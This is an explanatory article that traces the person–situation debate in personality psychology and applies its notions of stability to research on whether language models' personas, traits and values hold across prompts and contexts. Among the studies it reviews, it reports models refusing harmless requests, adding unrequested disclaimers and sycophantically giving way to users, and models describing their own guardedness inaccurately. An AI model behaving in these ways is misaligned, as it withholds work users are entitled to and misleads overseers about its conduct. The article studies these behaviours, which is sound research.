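# The person–situation debate and whether the personas and values of language models are stable traits

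## Mischel's challenge to personality traits and how psychologists answered it

The person–situation debate in personality psychology is about how much of people's behavior comes from their lasting characteristics and how much from their circumstances. The American psychologist Walter Mischel started it in 1968 with his book *Personality and Assessment*, which argued that people behave too differently from one situation to the next for broad personality traits to predict much. Psychologists argued over this claim into the 1980s, and in the process they distinguished between kinds of stability. Researchers now use these distinctions to ask whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have a personality and values of their own or different ones for every prompt.

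A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way that is stronger in some people than in others. Most psychologists work with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (which some researchers score in reverse, as emotional stability). One current definition, quoted in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, adds that the patterns must be "consistent over time and across relevant situations". The debate was about whether they are consistent across situations.

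Psychologists measure such consistency with a correlation, written r, which ranges from −1 to +1. It is high when people who score above others on one measure also score above them on another, and near zero when one score does not help predict the other. Cross-situational consistency is the correlation between individuals' scores for the same behaviour in two situations. To measure it for cheating, a researcher could record how much each child in a school cheats on an arithmetic test and at a game, then correlate the two sets of scores.

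### The argument of 1968

Mischel started from trait psychology's apparent assumption that people behave consistently across situations. If a disposition towards conscientiousness directly produces conscientious acts, the more conscientious of two people should act more conscientiously almost everywhere. Looking back on the book in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) traced research on this assumption to Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who published their studies of schoolchildren in 1928. More than 10,000 children took part, according to Krahé in *Personality and Social Psychology*. The studies tested whether a child who behaved dishonestly in one setting would do so in others, and found low correlations between settings.

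A year later Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of specific behaviors, such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals, and compared them across 21 situations. The average correlation was about .14. Mischel writes that the result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the field for social psychology.

Mischel also cited the record of personality questionnaires. When researchers correlated a questionnaire score with something they had measured in another way, they repeatedly found values between .20 and .30. He proposed calling these values the "personality coefficient" in a passage reprinted in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009). Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit to .40 in 1980. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so a correlation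 of .30 leaves 91% of the variation in behaviour unaccounted for. Mischel granted that questionnaires often correlate much better with other questionnaires, but two questionnaires can agree without either being closely related to behaviour.

Mischel concluded that broad traits are "excessively crude, gross units" for describing how people deal with the situations they meet. He did not conclude that people have no personality, or that their personality changes completely from one year to the next. Krahé points out that nobody in the debate seriously disputed stability over time. People's ratings of their own traits correlate at .70 or more over intervals of up to thirty years. Many psychologists nevertheless read the book as an attempt to abolish their subject. Mischel recalls that he was the correct answer to a state licensing exam question about which psychologist does not believe in personality.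 He thought that answer was defensible if "personality" means describing people with adjectives that leave out the situation. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, a recent study of schoolchildren, still describes him as dismissing stable traits altogether.

Other psychologists, the situationists, went further than the book's evidence. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, sets out their argument in steps. They argued that there is a low limit on how well personality measures can predict behaviour, and that situations therefore matter more than traits. They concluded that personality testing is a waste of time and that ordinary people are mistaken when they see steady characters in one another. But the limit on prediction does not by itself show that situations matter more. What traits leave unexplained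 may come from the situation, from measurement error, or from different people responding differently to the same situation.

### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the critics had relied too heavily on single acts. A single act depends on mood, company and chance as well as on the person, so it is a poor measure of personality, just as one exam question is a poor test of a student. Over many occasions, these other influences tend to cancel out.

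How fast they cancel is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that any two single acts correlate at r across people. Then r is the share of the variation in one act that belongs to the person, and 1 − r is the share peculiar to the occasion. Averaging k acts leaves the person's part as it was and shrinks the rest to (1 − r)/k. Two such averages, each over k different occasions, therefore correlate at r divided by r + (1 − r)/k, which rearranges into a formula that psychologists call Spearman–Brown:

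kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = .2 and k = 20, this comes to 4/4.8, or .83. Newcomb's .14, over 21 situations, comes to .77. So the .14 that dismayed him is compatible with the boys differing reliably in how extraverted they were over the whole summer.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested the idea in everyday life. They gave 42 students watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students reported what they were feeling and doing, for a total of 3,512 reports. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but averages were stable over time and consistent between situations as different as work and recreation, or being with others and being alone. Average positive feeling, for instance, correlated at .79 across three weeks. The reports were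 mostly of feelings, which may well be more stable than behavior.

Averaging helps predict a person's average behavior much more than it helps predict any single act. On the same assumptions, if single acts correlate at r = .2, a person's average over 20 acts correlates at about .41 with their next act, and even an average over infinitely many acts would reach only .45. That limit matters little to an employer hiring for a job that will last for years, but it leaves averaging of rather little use to someone who needs to know what a person will do on one particular afternoon.

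Averaging can also hide the difference between stability in similar situations and consistency across different ones. In a 1982 study of 63 students at Carleton College, Mischel and Philip Peake found that friendliness and conscientiousness were very stable when the same or a similar situation recurred, but showed little consistency between different types of situation. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares averaging to a meteorology that studies only climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it doesn't explain why the weather changes.

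### How large is a correlation of .40?

In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer examined the .40 ceiling. They reasoned that a correlation of .40 looks small next to a perfect 1, but the situationists were comparing traits with situations, and nobody had expressed the effects of situations as correlations. They calculated these correlations for some of the most famous experiments in social psychology, and W. W. Norton's chapter lists the results. Helping a stranger correlated at −.39 with being in a hurry and −.38 with the number of bystanders, so people helped less when they were rushed or when more bystanders were present. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks, obedience correlated at .42 with the victim's isolation and .36 with the authority figure's nearness. Attitude change correlated at −.36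 with the size of an incentive.

These were classic experiments, so their effects were probably larger than usual. When Richard and colleagues reviewed social psychology experiments more broadly in 2003, they found a typical effect of .21, with about two thirds of the experiments between .06 and .36. By that standard, the "personality coefficient" is respectable. It also has some practical use. Someone using a test that correlates at .40 with an outcome can correctly predict which of two equally common results will follow about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

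Traits predict behavior about as well as situations do, so the low ceiling on trait correlations does not show that situations matter more. But this finding supports traits less than it may seem to. The size of an experimental effect depends on how different the experimenter made the conditions, so the ranking of persons and situations can change from one experiment to another. The finding also doesn't explain why Newcomb's correlation was only .14, so that the most talkative boy at the table was not the most talkative boy elsewhere.

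### If–then profiles

Mischel's own answer, which he sketched in 1973 and developed with Yuichi Shoda two decades later, was that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. In their theory, a personality is a network of mental units: ways of classifying people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans people use to act. People differ in which units come readily to mind and in how the units are connected. Features of a situation activate some units, which activate or inhibit others, and this process leads to behavior. The connections stay the same across situations even though different units become active.

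A stable network of this kind will produce variable behaviour, but the variation follows a repeatable pattern. This pattern is called an if–then profile, in which a person acts one way in one kind of situation and another way in a different kind. The kind of situation depends on how the person interprets it. Many different things can happen "in the dining hall" or "during woodwork", and the network responds to features that mean something to the person, such as being teased or ignored. Mischel gives the example of people who are especially anxious about rejection. When such a person's partner pays attention to someone else, they may read it as abandonment and respond with rage. Overall they may be no angrier than other people, and at times they are exceptionally caring, so an average of their hostility would miss what is distinctive about them.

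The theory depends on the patterns repeating, and evidence that they do came from another summer camp, a residential programme for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Observers followed the children, aged 7 to 13, for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. To find out which situations mattered, the researchers asked children and staff to describe other children and noted the conditions they attached ("when someone teases him about his glasses"). The descriptions mainly distinguished friendly from unfriendly encounters, and adults from other children. The researchers used these distinctions to choose five situations: another child teased, provoked or threatened the child; another child made a friendly approach; an adult praised the child; an adult gave a warning; and an adult imposed a "time out" from the group's activity.

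Almost every child is more aggressive when teased than when praised. To isolate what was distinctive about each child, the researchers scored the child's behaviour in each situation relative to the other children's in the same situation. They then divided each child's encounters into two separate samples and correlated the child's profile over the five situations in one sample with the profile in the other. If a child had only a general level of aggression plus random fluctuation, these correlations should have averaged zero. Mischel and Shoda report averages of .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. Child 9, for example, was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning and less aggressive than most when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the rest, when approached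 in a friendly way. The children's ranking on aggression also changed a good deal from one type of situation to another, as Newcomb would have predicted.

Mischel and Shoda returned to the Carleton data and found that students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. However, their if–then profiles had an average stability near .5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. People who believe they are consistent may therefore be right in the sense that their if–then profiles are stable, although researchers had been measuring consistency across situations.

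The evidence that if–then profiles are stable is limited. The camp figures are average correlations across only five points, the children were unusual, and the two lowest figures are small. Funder compares them with a 2008 study by Fournier and colleagues, which found a stability of about .80 for people's general dispositions but only about .30 for their if–then profiles, a number that he says "might sound familiar". Part of the problem is statistical, because a profile is what remains after removing the person's general level and the situation's general effect, and such remainders are noisy. It is also unclear how finely to divide situations. Mary dominates at work and gives way at home, but at home she may give way about dinner and not about money. Each finer division predicts better but explains less, until the profile only lists what Mary does.

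However, *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reports two studies that divided up the variation in students' Big Five scores across a range of situations. In both, individual patterns of response to situations accounted for about as much of the variation as trait differences between persons. Each accounted for about 12% in one study and about 20% in the other, while differences between situations accounted for about 12% in both.

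### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a whole distribution of momentary states, which makes the variation in a person's behaviour part of the trait. On this view, someone's extraversion is a record of how often they act at each level of extraversion, from very withdrawn to very outgoing.

Fleeson obtained such records by having people carry handheld computers for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour on the five traits several times a day, on a scale of 1 to 7. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) reports that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than average behaviour varied from person to person. Behaviour varied as much as emotion did. But people's averages in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages in another. Fleeson concluded that the situationists were right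 that a person's behaviour changes from moment to moment, and that the trait psychologists were right that its average is stable.

The two findings are consistent, because averaging many acts that each carry a weak signal of a trait gives a very steady result. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* summarizes later work in which differences between people account for .18 to .33 of the variation in Big Five states. With a value of .2 and five reports a day for a week, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of .90.

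A person's average behavior may be stable from week to week partly because ordinary weeks contain much the same mixture of lectures, meals and parties. Somebody who emigrates or goes to prison might keep the old average or settle at a new one, and we can't predict which from a correlation between two similar weeks. The distribution of a person's behavior also doesn't explain why they were withdrawn on Tuesday and outgoing on Wednesday. Fleeson agrees that explaining this requires an account of how people respond to situations, which is what Mischel and Shoda sought.

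### Four things that "stable" can mean

Much of the disagreement came from people using one word for several things. These meanings can be separated with an example in which Ana, Ben and Carla score 9, 7 and 5 for talkativeness at a party, and 4, 3 and 2 while standing in a queue.

Mean-level stability means that the average score stays the same from one context to another. It is absent here, since the average falls from 7 to 3. Rank-order stability means that individuals keep their order on one trait or value, and here they keep it perfectly, with a correlation of 1. When trait psychologists called traits stable, they chiefly meant rank-order stability. Krahé notes that critics often attacked the much stronger claim that people behave the same way everywhere, which hardly any trait psychologist held. Even a steady average would not have established that claim, because it can hide one person's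 score rising while another's falls.

Ipsative stability means that the ordering of traits or values within one person stays the same. Suppose Ana scores 9 for talkativeness and 6 for patience at the party, but 4 and 8 in the queue. The order of her two traits has reversed, although she is still the most talkative of the three people.

A fourth person, Dan, illustrates if–then stability. He scores 4 for talkativeness at the party, the lowest of the group, and 5 in the queue, the highest. If he does the same at every party and in every queue, his if–then profile is perfectly stable, and anyone who knows him can predict how talkative he will be. Yet adding him to the group lowers the correlation between the two situations from 1 to about −.06. A low cross-situational correlation can therefore come from a group of erratic people or from a few very regular ones like Dan, and researchers can tell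 which only by observing people repeatedly in each situation. They can ask the same four questions about LLMs, using prompts as the situations.

Few psychologists today would defend the situationist position, but from the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris revived it to argue that most people lack virtues such as compassion. Part of their evidence, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), is an experiment in which people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Experiments like this put different people in each condition, so they measure how the average changes but cannot show whether the people readiest to help in one condition would also have been the readiest in the other. They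 are therefore no evidence against compassion as a trait in the psychologist's sense, which concerns how people rank relative to one another. But the virtue of compassion requires more than ranking above other people. If nearly everyone stops helping when a stranger sits still, someone can be more compassionate than most people and still not help.

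## Whether personality questionnaires measure a trait in an LLM

An LLM will fill in a personality questionnaire when prompted, and researchers can score its answers as they would a person's. Whether the score means anything depends on the test's reliability and criterion validity. Reliability is how consistently a test measures whatever it measures. Psychologists often estimate it with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when respondents who agree with one item about extraversion also agree with the others. Criterion validity is how well the score correlates with the outcomes it should predict outside the test, especially behaviour. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten questions about shoe size would get consistent answers but would not measure extraversion.

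Both properties concern differences among many respondents, so anyone who tests an LLM has to decide what counts as a respondent. Much of the disagreement about these tests comes from researchers deciding this differently.

### The study of 18 models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They presented each item separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and counted the most probable point on the answer scale as the model's answer.

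The researchers could not calculate correlations from a single set of a model's answers, so they put every item into 1,250 different prompts. These combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing the item and five ways of describing the answer scale. Each prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched the biography. One biography begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father."

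The larger models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, did well. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. In base models, which lack this training, the average correlations were between −.01 and .05. The researchers checked criterion validity with 11 further scales of mood, aggression, values and creativity. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores, for instance, correlated at .74 with its scores for valuing achievement.

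They then tried to set the traits with prompts. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to ask for each trait at nine levels. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores differed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels. Finally, they used the same trait descriptions to prompt four models to write social media posts, and a text-analysis program rated the personality expressed in them. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

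### Personas as respondents

The respondents in these correlations are personas. A persona is the character an LLM presents, either its default assistant character or one that a prompt tells it to play. High reliability here means that when one model plays both an aquarium blogger and a roofer, whichever character agrees with one item about extraversion tends to agree with the others. We can't infer from it how extraverted the model is without an assigned biography, or whether it is more extraverted than other models. Similarly, if one actor answered the questionnaire in 1,250 roles, the scores could be highly reliable, but they would describe the roles.

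The 11 outside criteria are also questionnaires, so a high correlation with them may not extend to behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ran the experiment with social media posts to address it. But the adjectives in the prompt influenced both the questionnaire scores and the posts. The prompted level of a trait correlated with the posts at between .68 and .82 on average, depending on the model, so someone who knew the prompt would probably learn little more from the questionnaire. The comparison with people also favours the models, because the researchers spread their personas from one extreme of each trait to the other, and a wider spread raises a correlation.

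The abstract of the published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), claims that the measurements are reliable and valid for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", and it calls the personality "synthetic". The results support this claim, which is about what models produce when prompted, not whether a model has a personality of its own. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García calls the question of whether LLMs have a personality "a loaded question" and warns that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still behave aggressively. In places, the preprint makes a stronger claim, such as that the test answers capture "latent LLM personality levels". The design cannot show that, because the levels came from the prompts.

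### Response bias

To study the models themselves, a researcher has to treat each model as one respondent. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did this with 56 models and no personas. They compared the models with large samples of people on 29 measures of the Big Five and of risk-taking, including questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

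Meyer and colleagues' method relies on reverse-worded items. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates high neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism, so a consistent respondent who agrees with the first should disagree with the second. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* had already reported in 2023 that LLMs often agree with both an item and its reverse. Meyer and colleagues worked out how much of the difference between models comes from this tendency.

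They assume that each answer combines a trait level, θ, with a response bias, b, which is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says. If m is the midpoint of the answer scale, a respondent's average answers are:

- direct items: θ + b
- reverse-worded items: 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the direct items and 2 on the reversed ones. One with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both. Differences in the trait therefore move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If the two averages correlate at ρ across respondents, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences.

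For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the 56 models, so response bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across the five traits, the range was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

Bias also made unbalanced tests look reliable. When all or nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, the models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. But when half the items were reversed, the answers hardly correlated with one another. Behavioural tasks had the same problem. If the risky choice in a gambling task is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will look like a risk-taker.

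Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300-item test and found high reliability, but the two results are compatible. Within one model, the response bias is probably about the same for every persona. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlations between scores, so they would reflect the variation the prompts created. Between models, the bias varies a lot while the traits vary little.

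The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, so it can be high because the biases are large or because the models are alike. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores, and that four of the five traits merged into one. If every chatbot is about equally agreeable, a questionnaire cannot rank them on agreeableness, but a user will still find each of them agreeable.

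More capable models have less response bias. On a measure where the average person scored .09, the ten proprietary models averaged .23 and the open ones .48, so newer models may have even less bias. Each model's bias is also fairly stable, at least within one type of test. This could help explain why *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found stable, model-specific information in repeated tests, although models were harder to recognize from their profiles when the language changed. A habit of choosing high numbers can consistently distinguish one model from another even though it isn't the trait the questionnaire names.

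Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that LLMs have no dispositions. Many of the questionnaire items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a chatbot, and a test designed for LLMs might measure dispositions better.

### A questionnaire designed for chatbots

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces such a test. Its 300 items concern chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five had alphas of at least .93. Response bias is a less likely explanation here because about half of the directly worded items in the original pool were reversed, although the boldness and verbosity scales kept few of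 the reversed items.

Contreras then had each model reply five times to 20 ordinary user prompts. Three LLMs rated all 2,500 replies on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The human and LLM ratings of a model's behaviour correlated at .51 on average, so there were real differences for a questionnaire to predict. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09.

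Guardedness is the clearest case of a mismatch between the models' own answers and people's ratings. People rated it more reliably than any other quality, yet their ratings correlated at −.14 with the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but with 25 models, zero is within the margin of error. Models that described themselves as verbose hardly wrote more words than the others (r = .12).

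With so few models and prompts, the study could have missed modest relationships. The human ratings were also noisy, but four of the five correlations remain between −.18 and .26 after correcting for this. The self-descriptions also depended on question format. When Contreras asked about the same behaviours through multiple-choice scenarios, the models ranked in an unrelated order.

### Answers to real queries

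Contreras compared models with one another, whereas Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, studied ipsative agreement by comparing the ordering of traits and values within each model. They gave eight open models two questionnaires about the Big Five and two about ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. They also used 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice columns, each with five ready-made answers. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close these answers were to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires. Their responses showed which answers went with which values and traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write each answer and used these probabilities to rank its values and traits.

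| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire with the other | .74 | .77 |
| Longer questionnaire with answers to queries | .31 | .26 |
| Shorter questionnaire with answers to queries | .28 | .11 |

*Average rank correlations over eight models, from Song and colleagues.*

Their explanation is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. For example, "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. Models could usually identify the trait or value behind such an item, but could rarely do so for answers to real queries. A model can therefore answer a questionnaire consistently by recognizing the subject and describing a good assistant, even if it behaves differently elsewhere.

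The low correlations may partly reflect noise in the second measure. How likely a model is to write a particular answer depends on the answer's length and wording as well as the model's values. Each model's correlation was also based on a ranking of only five traits, and these correlations ranged from −.80 to .90.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap using tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

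### How far the comparison with Mischel goes

This gap between questionnaires and behaviour resembles the one Mischel complained of in people, where correlations seldom passed .30. However, the standard replies to Mischel work less well for LLMs. Epstein proposed averaging behaviour over many acts, but Contreras had already averaged human ratings of each model's behaviour, with a median of 37 ratings per model, and the correlation was still .09.

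Questionnaires also may not measure the same thing in LLMs as in people. Response bias accounts for only a small share of people's answers to Big Five items, which mostly reflect the trait, so Mischel asked how much a real difference between people could predict. When a model answers without a persona, it is doubtful that its score reflects the named trait. People have also watched themselves act for years, whereas Contreras suggests that an LLM's self-description comes from training that shapes how an assistant talks about itself without making its behaviour match.

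The questionnaires' failure is weaker evidence against traits in LLMs than Mischel's data were against traits in people. Newcomb's camp records compared one behaviour with another, while the LLM studies mostly compare a model's behaviour with its description of itself. Contreras's raters saw fairly consistent differences in how guarded the models were, so a model may have a stable tendency that it does not report.

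### What prompted profiles change

Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that prompted profiles do change what models write. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted Flan-PaLM 540B for extremely high neuroticism, its posts often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous". When they prompted it for extremely low neuroticism, common words included "happy" and "relaxing". *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, reports that prompted Big Five profiles also affect results on capability and safety tests.

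This is good evidence of controllability, the extent to which prompting an LLM for certain traits produces those traits and not others. A developer who prompts a chatbot to be cheerful can use a questionnaire as a first check that the prompt had some effect, but the questionnaire is less useful for predicting what the chatbot will do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the Big Five answers of 11 models playing personas were about as internally consistent as people's, but Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at only about .06 to .07. When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but were no more sycophantic, although an agreeable person may not give way in an argument either.

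Song and colleagues found the same split when they told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a right-wing person. On the longer values questionnaire, the models' scores moved in the direction predicted by European survey data in 62 of 80 comparisons. The scores for their answers to real queries did so in 40 of 80, the number expected by chance.

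## Whether an LLM's values and personas hold when the context changes

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, found that a chat about chess changes the values an LLM expresses, and concluded that an LLM is not an individual. A model's answers ought to change when a prompt tells it to answer as a right-wing person, but chatting about chess ought not to affect how much it values tradition.

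The researchers instead describe an LLM as a "superposition of perspectives". The phrase comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. Similarly, an LLM can write from many points of view, and each prompt selects one. On this account, no neutral prompt could show the model's own values, since even the choice of language selects a perspective. The researchers attribute this to training on text by many people and communities with different values.

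Other researchers had already compared LLMs to actors who pick a character to suit the context. A perspective is broader than a character. An automatically generated log file has a perspective, and so does code written by thousands of programmers, but neither has a character. A model might therefore express different values because a question looks like code, even though nobody has asked it to play anyone. This would be an unexpected perspective shift, in which context unrelated to values or traits changes the ones an LLM expresses.

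### Chess, jazz and C++

To look for such shifts, Kovač and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, a questionnaire on ten personal values and another on six cultural values, such as individualism and indulgence. They varied the context in three ways:

- GPT-3.5 first chatted with GPT-4, which played a human user, about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke.
- The question itself appeared as a chat message, Python code, C++ code, a LaTeX document or a configuration file.
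- The opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six music genres came before the question.

The researchers asked each question separately and repeated every questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options. Chat topics and text formats produced statistically significant shifts in all 16 values, and the music paragraphs did so in all but three. For example, GPT-3.5 scored higher on indulgence after a chat about a joke than after one about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the question was in C++.

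With so many repetitions, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so the researchers measured the size of the shifts with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). The largest change they found in studies of people was .53, both for people's valuation of conformity between the ages of 20 and 28 and for students' valuation of benevolence just after they read about how kind people are. GPT-3.5's largest change was 5.86, in its valuation of power between the chat and C++ formats.

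This comparison exaggerates the difference. The standard deviation for people reflects how much individuals differ, while the one for GPT-3.5 reflects only how much its score varies with the order of the answer options, which is probably much less. A half-point rise in an average score gives a d of .5 if the standard deviation is 1 point, but a d of 5 if it is a tenth of a point.

Ipsative stability, which concerns the order of values within one individual, allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on that standard deviation.

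| Same individual on two occasions | Average correlation between value priorities |
|---|---|
| People at 20 and at 28 | .59 |
| Soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan | .75 |
| GPT-3.5 after paragraphs on two music genres | .77 to .92 |
| GPT-3.5 after chats on two topics | .40 to .90 |
| GPT-3.5 in two text formats | .05 to .86 |

*Figures from Kovač and colleagues (2023). The ranges cover all pairs of contexts.*

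Text about jazz or gospel hardly changed GPT-3.5's priorities. The low correlations come from a few contexts. Every pair of chats with a correlation below .6 includes the joke, and every pair of formats below .6 includes Python or C++. Switching from a chat to a configuration file changed the priorities little, with a correlation of .86. So irrelevant context can change an LLM's values drastically, but most of the contexts in this experiment did not.

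### Changing values on request

The same paper gives a formula for controllability. The researchers told each model, for instance, that it was a person who attached extreme importance to power and achievement. They then rescaled its questionnaire scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated:

controllability = mean score on the targeted values − mean score on the other values

A model that scored .9 on power and achievement and .3 on everything else would get .6, the difference between the two. The researchers averaged this figure over prompts for different values. A model that ignored the prompts would average near zero, because the values it favours would raise its score under one prompt and lower it under the others.

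GPT-3.5 was the best of 16 models at adopting personal values on request, with a controllability score of .68, but its values also shifted without being asked to. Controllability also depended on the questionnaire. No model scored above .28 on cultural values or .40 on the Big Five.

### Gandalf after forty messages

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested in *Stick to your Role!* whether models can keep many characters distinct. They told 21 models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. Each character chatted about one of five topics with another copy of the model, which played a user, and then answered the values questionnaire. Using many characters let the researchers measure rank-order stability. If the ranking is stable and Gandalf scores above another character on benevolence after a chat about grammar, he should also do so after a joke.

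The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of .43 with the fictional characters and .50 with the real people. The human studies used for comparison found .57 over two years of childhood and .66 over eight years from age 20. When Mixtral played no character, its ipsative stability was .84, which is higher than in those studies. The researchers warn against calling this human-level stability, because the people had lived through years of change, while only the topic of conversation had changed for the model.

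Longer conversations made the characters less distinct. As the chats grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability with the fictional characters fell from .42 to about .16. Its ipsative stability stayed the same, both with and without a character. Each character still had a steady order of priorities, but these orders became more alike as the characters drifted towards one value profile. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training models to be assistants causes this drift.

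The drift is some evidence against the idea that an LLM is only a collection of perspectives. If no perspective were the default, we would not expect a chat about chess to make the characters more alike. This model seems to have default priorities that it returns to when the instruction to play Gandalf is far back in the conversation. However, the researchers tested long role-play with only one model.

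### Are people any steadier?

The case against treating LLMs as individuals relies on a contrast with people, whose values Kovač and colleagues describe as stable across contexts and over a lifetime. Their evidence is people's questionnaire scores, whereas Mischel's low correlations concerned behaviour. Irrelevant details of a situation also affect how people behave. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, cite experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Sensitivity to context may therefore not be enough to rule out treating LLMs as individuals, because it might rule out people too.

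It would be better to compare behaviour with behaviour, and the 2024 study allows a rough version of this. Kovač and colleagues also had the characters decide how many coins to give a beggar, whether to return a lost bag and how much time to spend on religious practice. The highest rank-order stability across chat topics was .31 for donations, .16 for the bag and .68 for religion. These figures look respectable next to the .14 that Newcomb found at his summer camp.

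But Newcomb compared different situations, while the characters faced the same task each time and only the preceding chat changed. Their donations were also averaged over many beggars, which should have made them steadier. People's averages are much steadier, correlating at around .9 from week to week in Fleeson's studies. So LLMs playing characters seem less stable than people, at least the models of 2023 and early 2024. The evidence that models answering as themselves are less stable than people is much weaker, since the best of them kept their priorities across chat topics about as well as people keep theirs over several years.

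### Newer models

Larger and more recent models are steadier, but they still vary. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called PERSIST and collected over two million responses from 25 open models, the largest with 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questionnaires covered the Big Five and three "dark" traits, including narcissism. The researchers asked the questions in 250 different orders and left the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

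Answers varied less in larger models, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above .3 on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that current LLMs may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. This conclusion goes well beyond the result, since a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of .3. The study also did not have people answer the questionnaire in 250 orders for comparison, and it did not measure behaviour.

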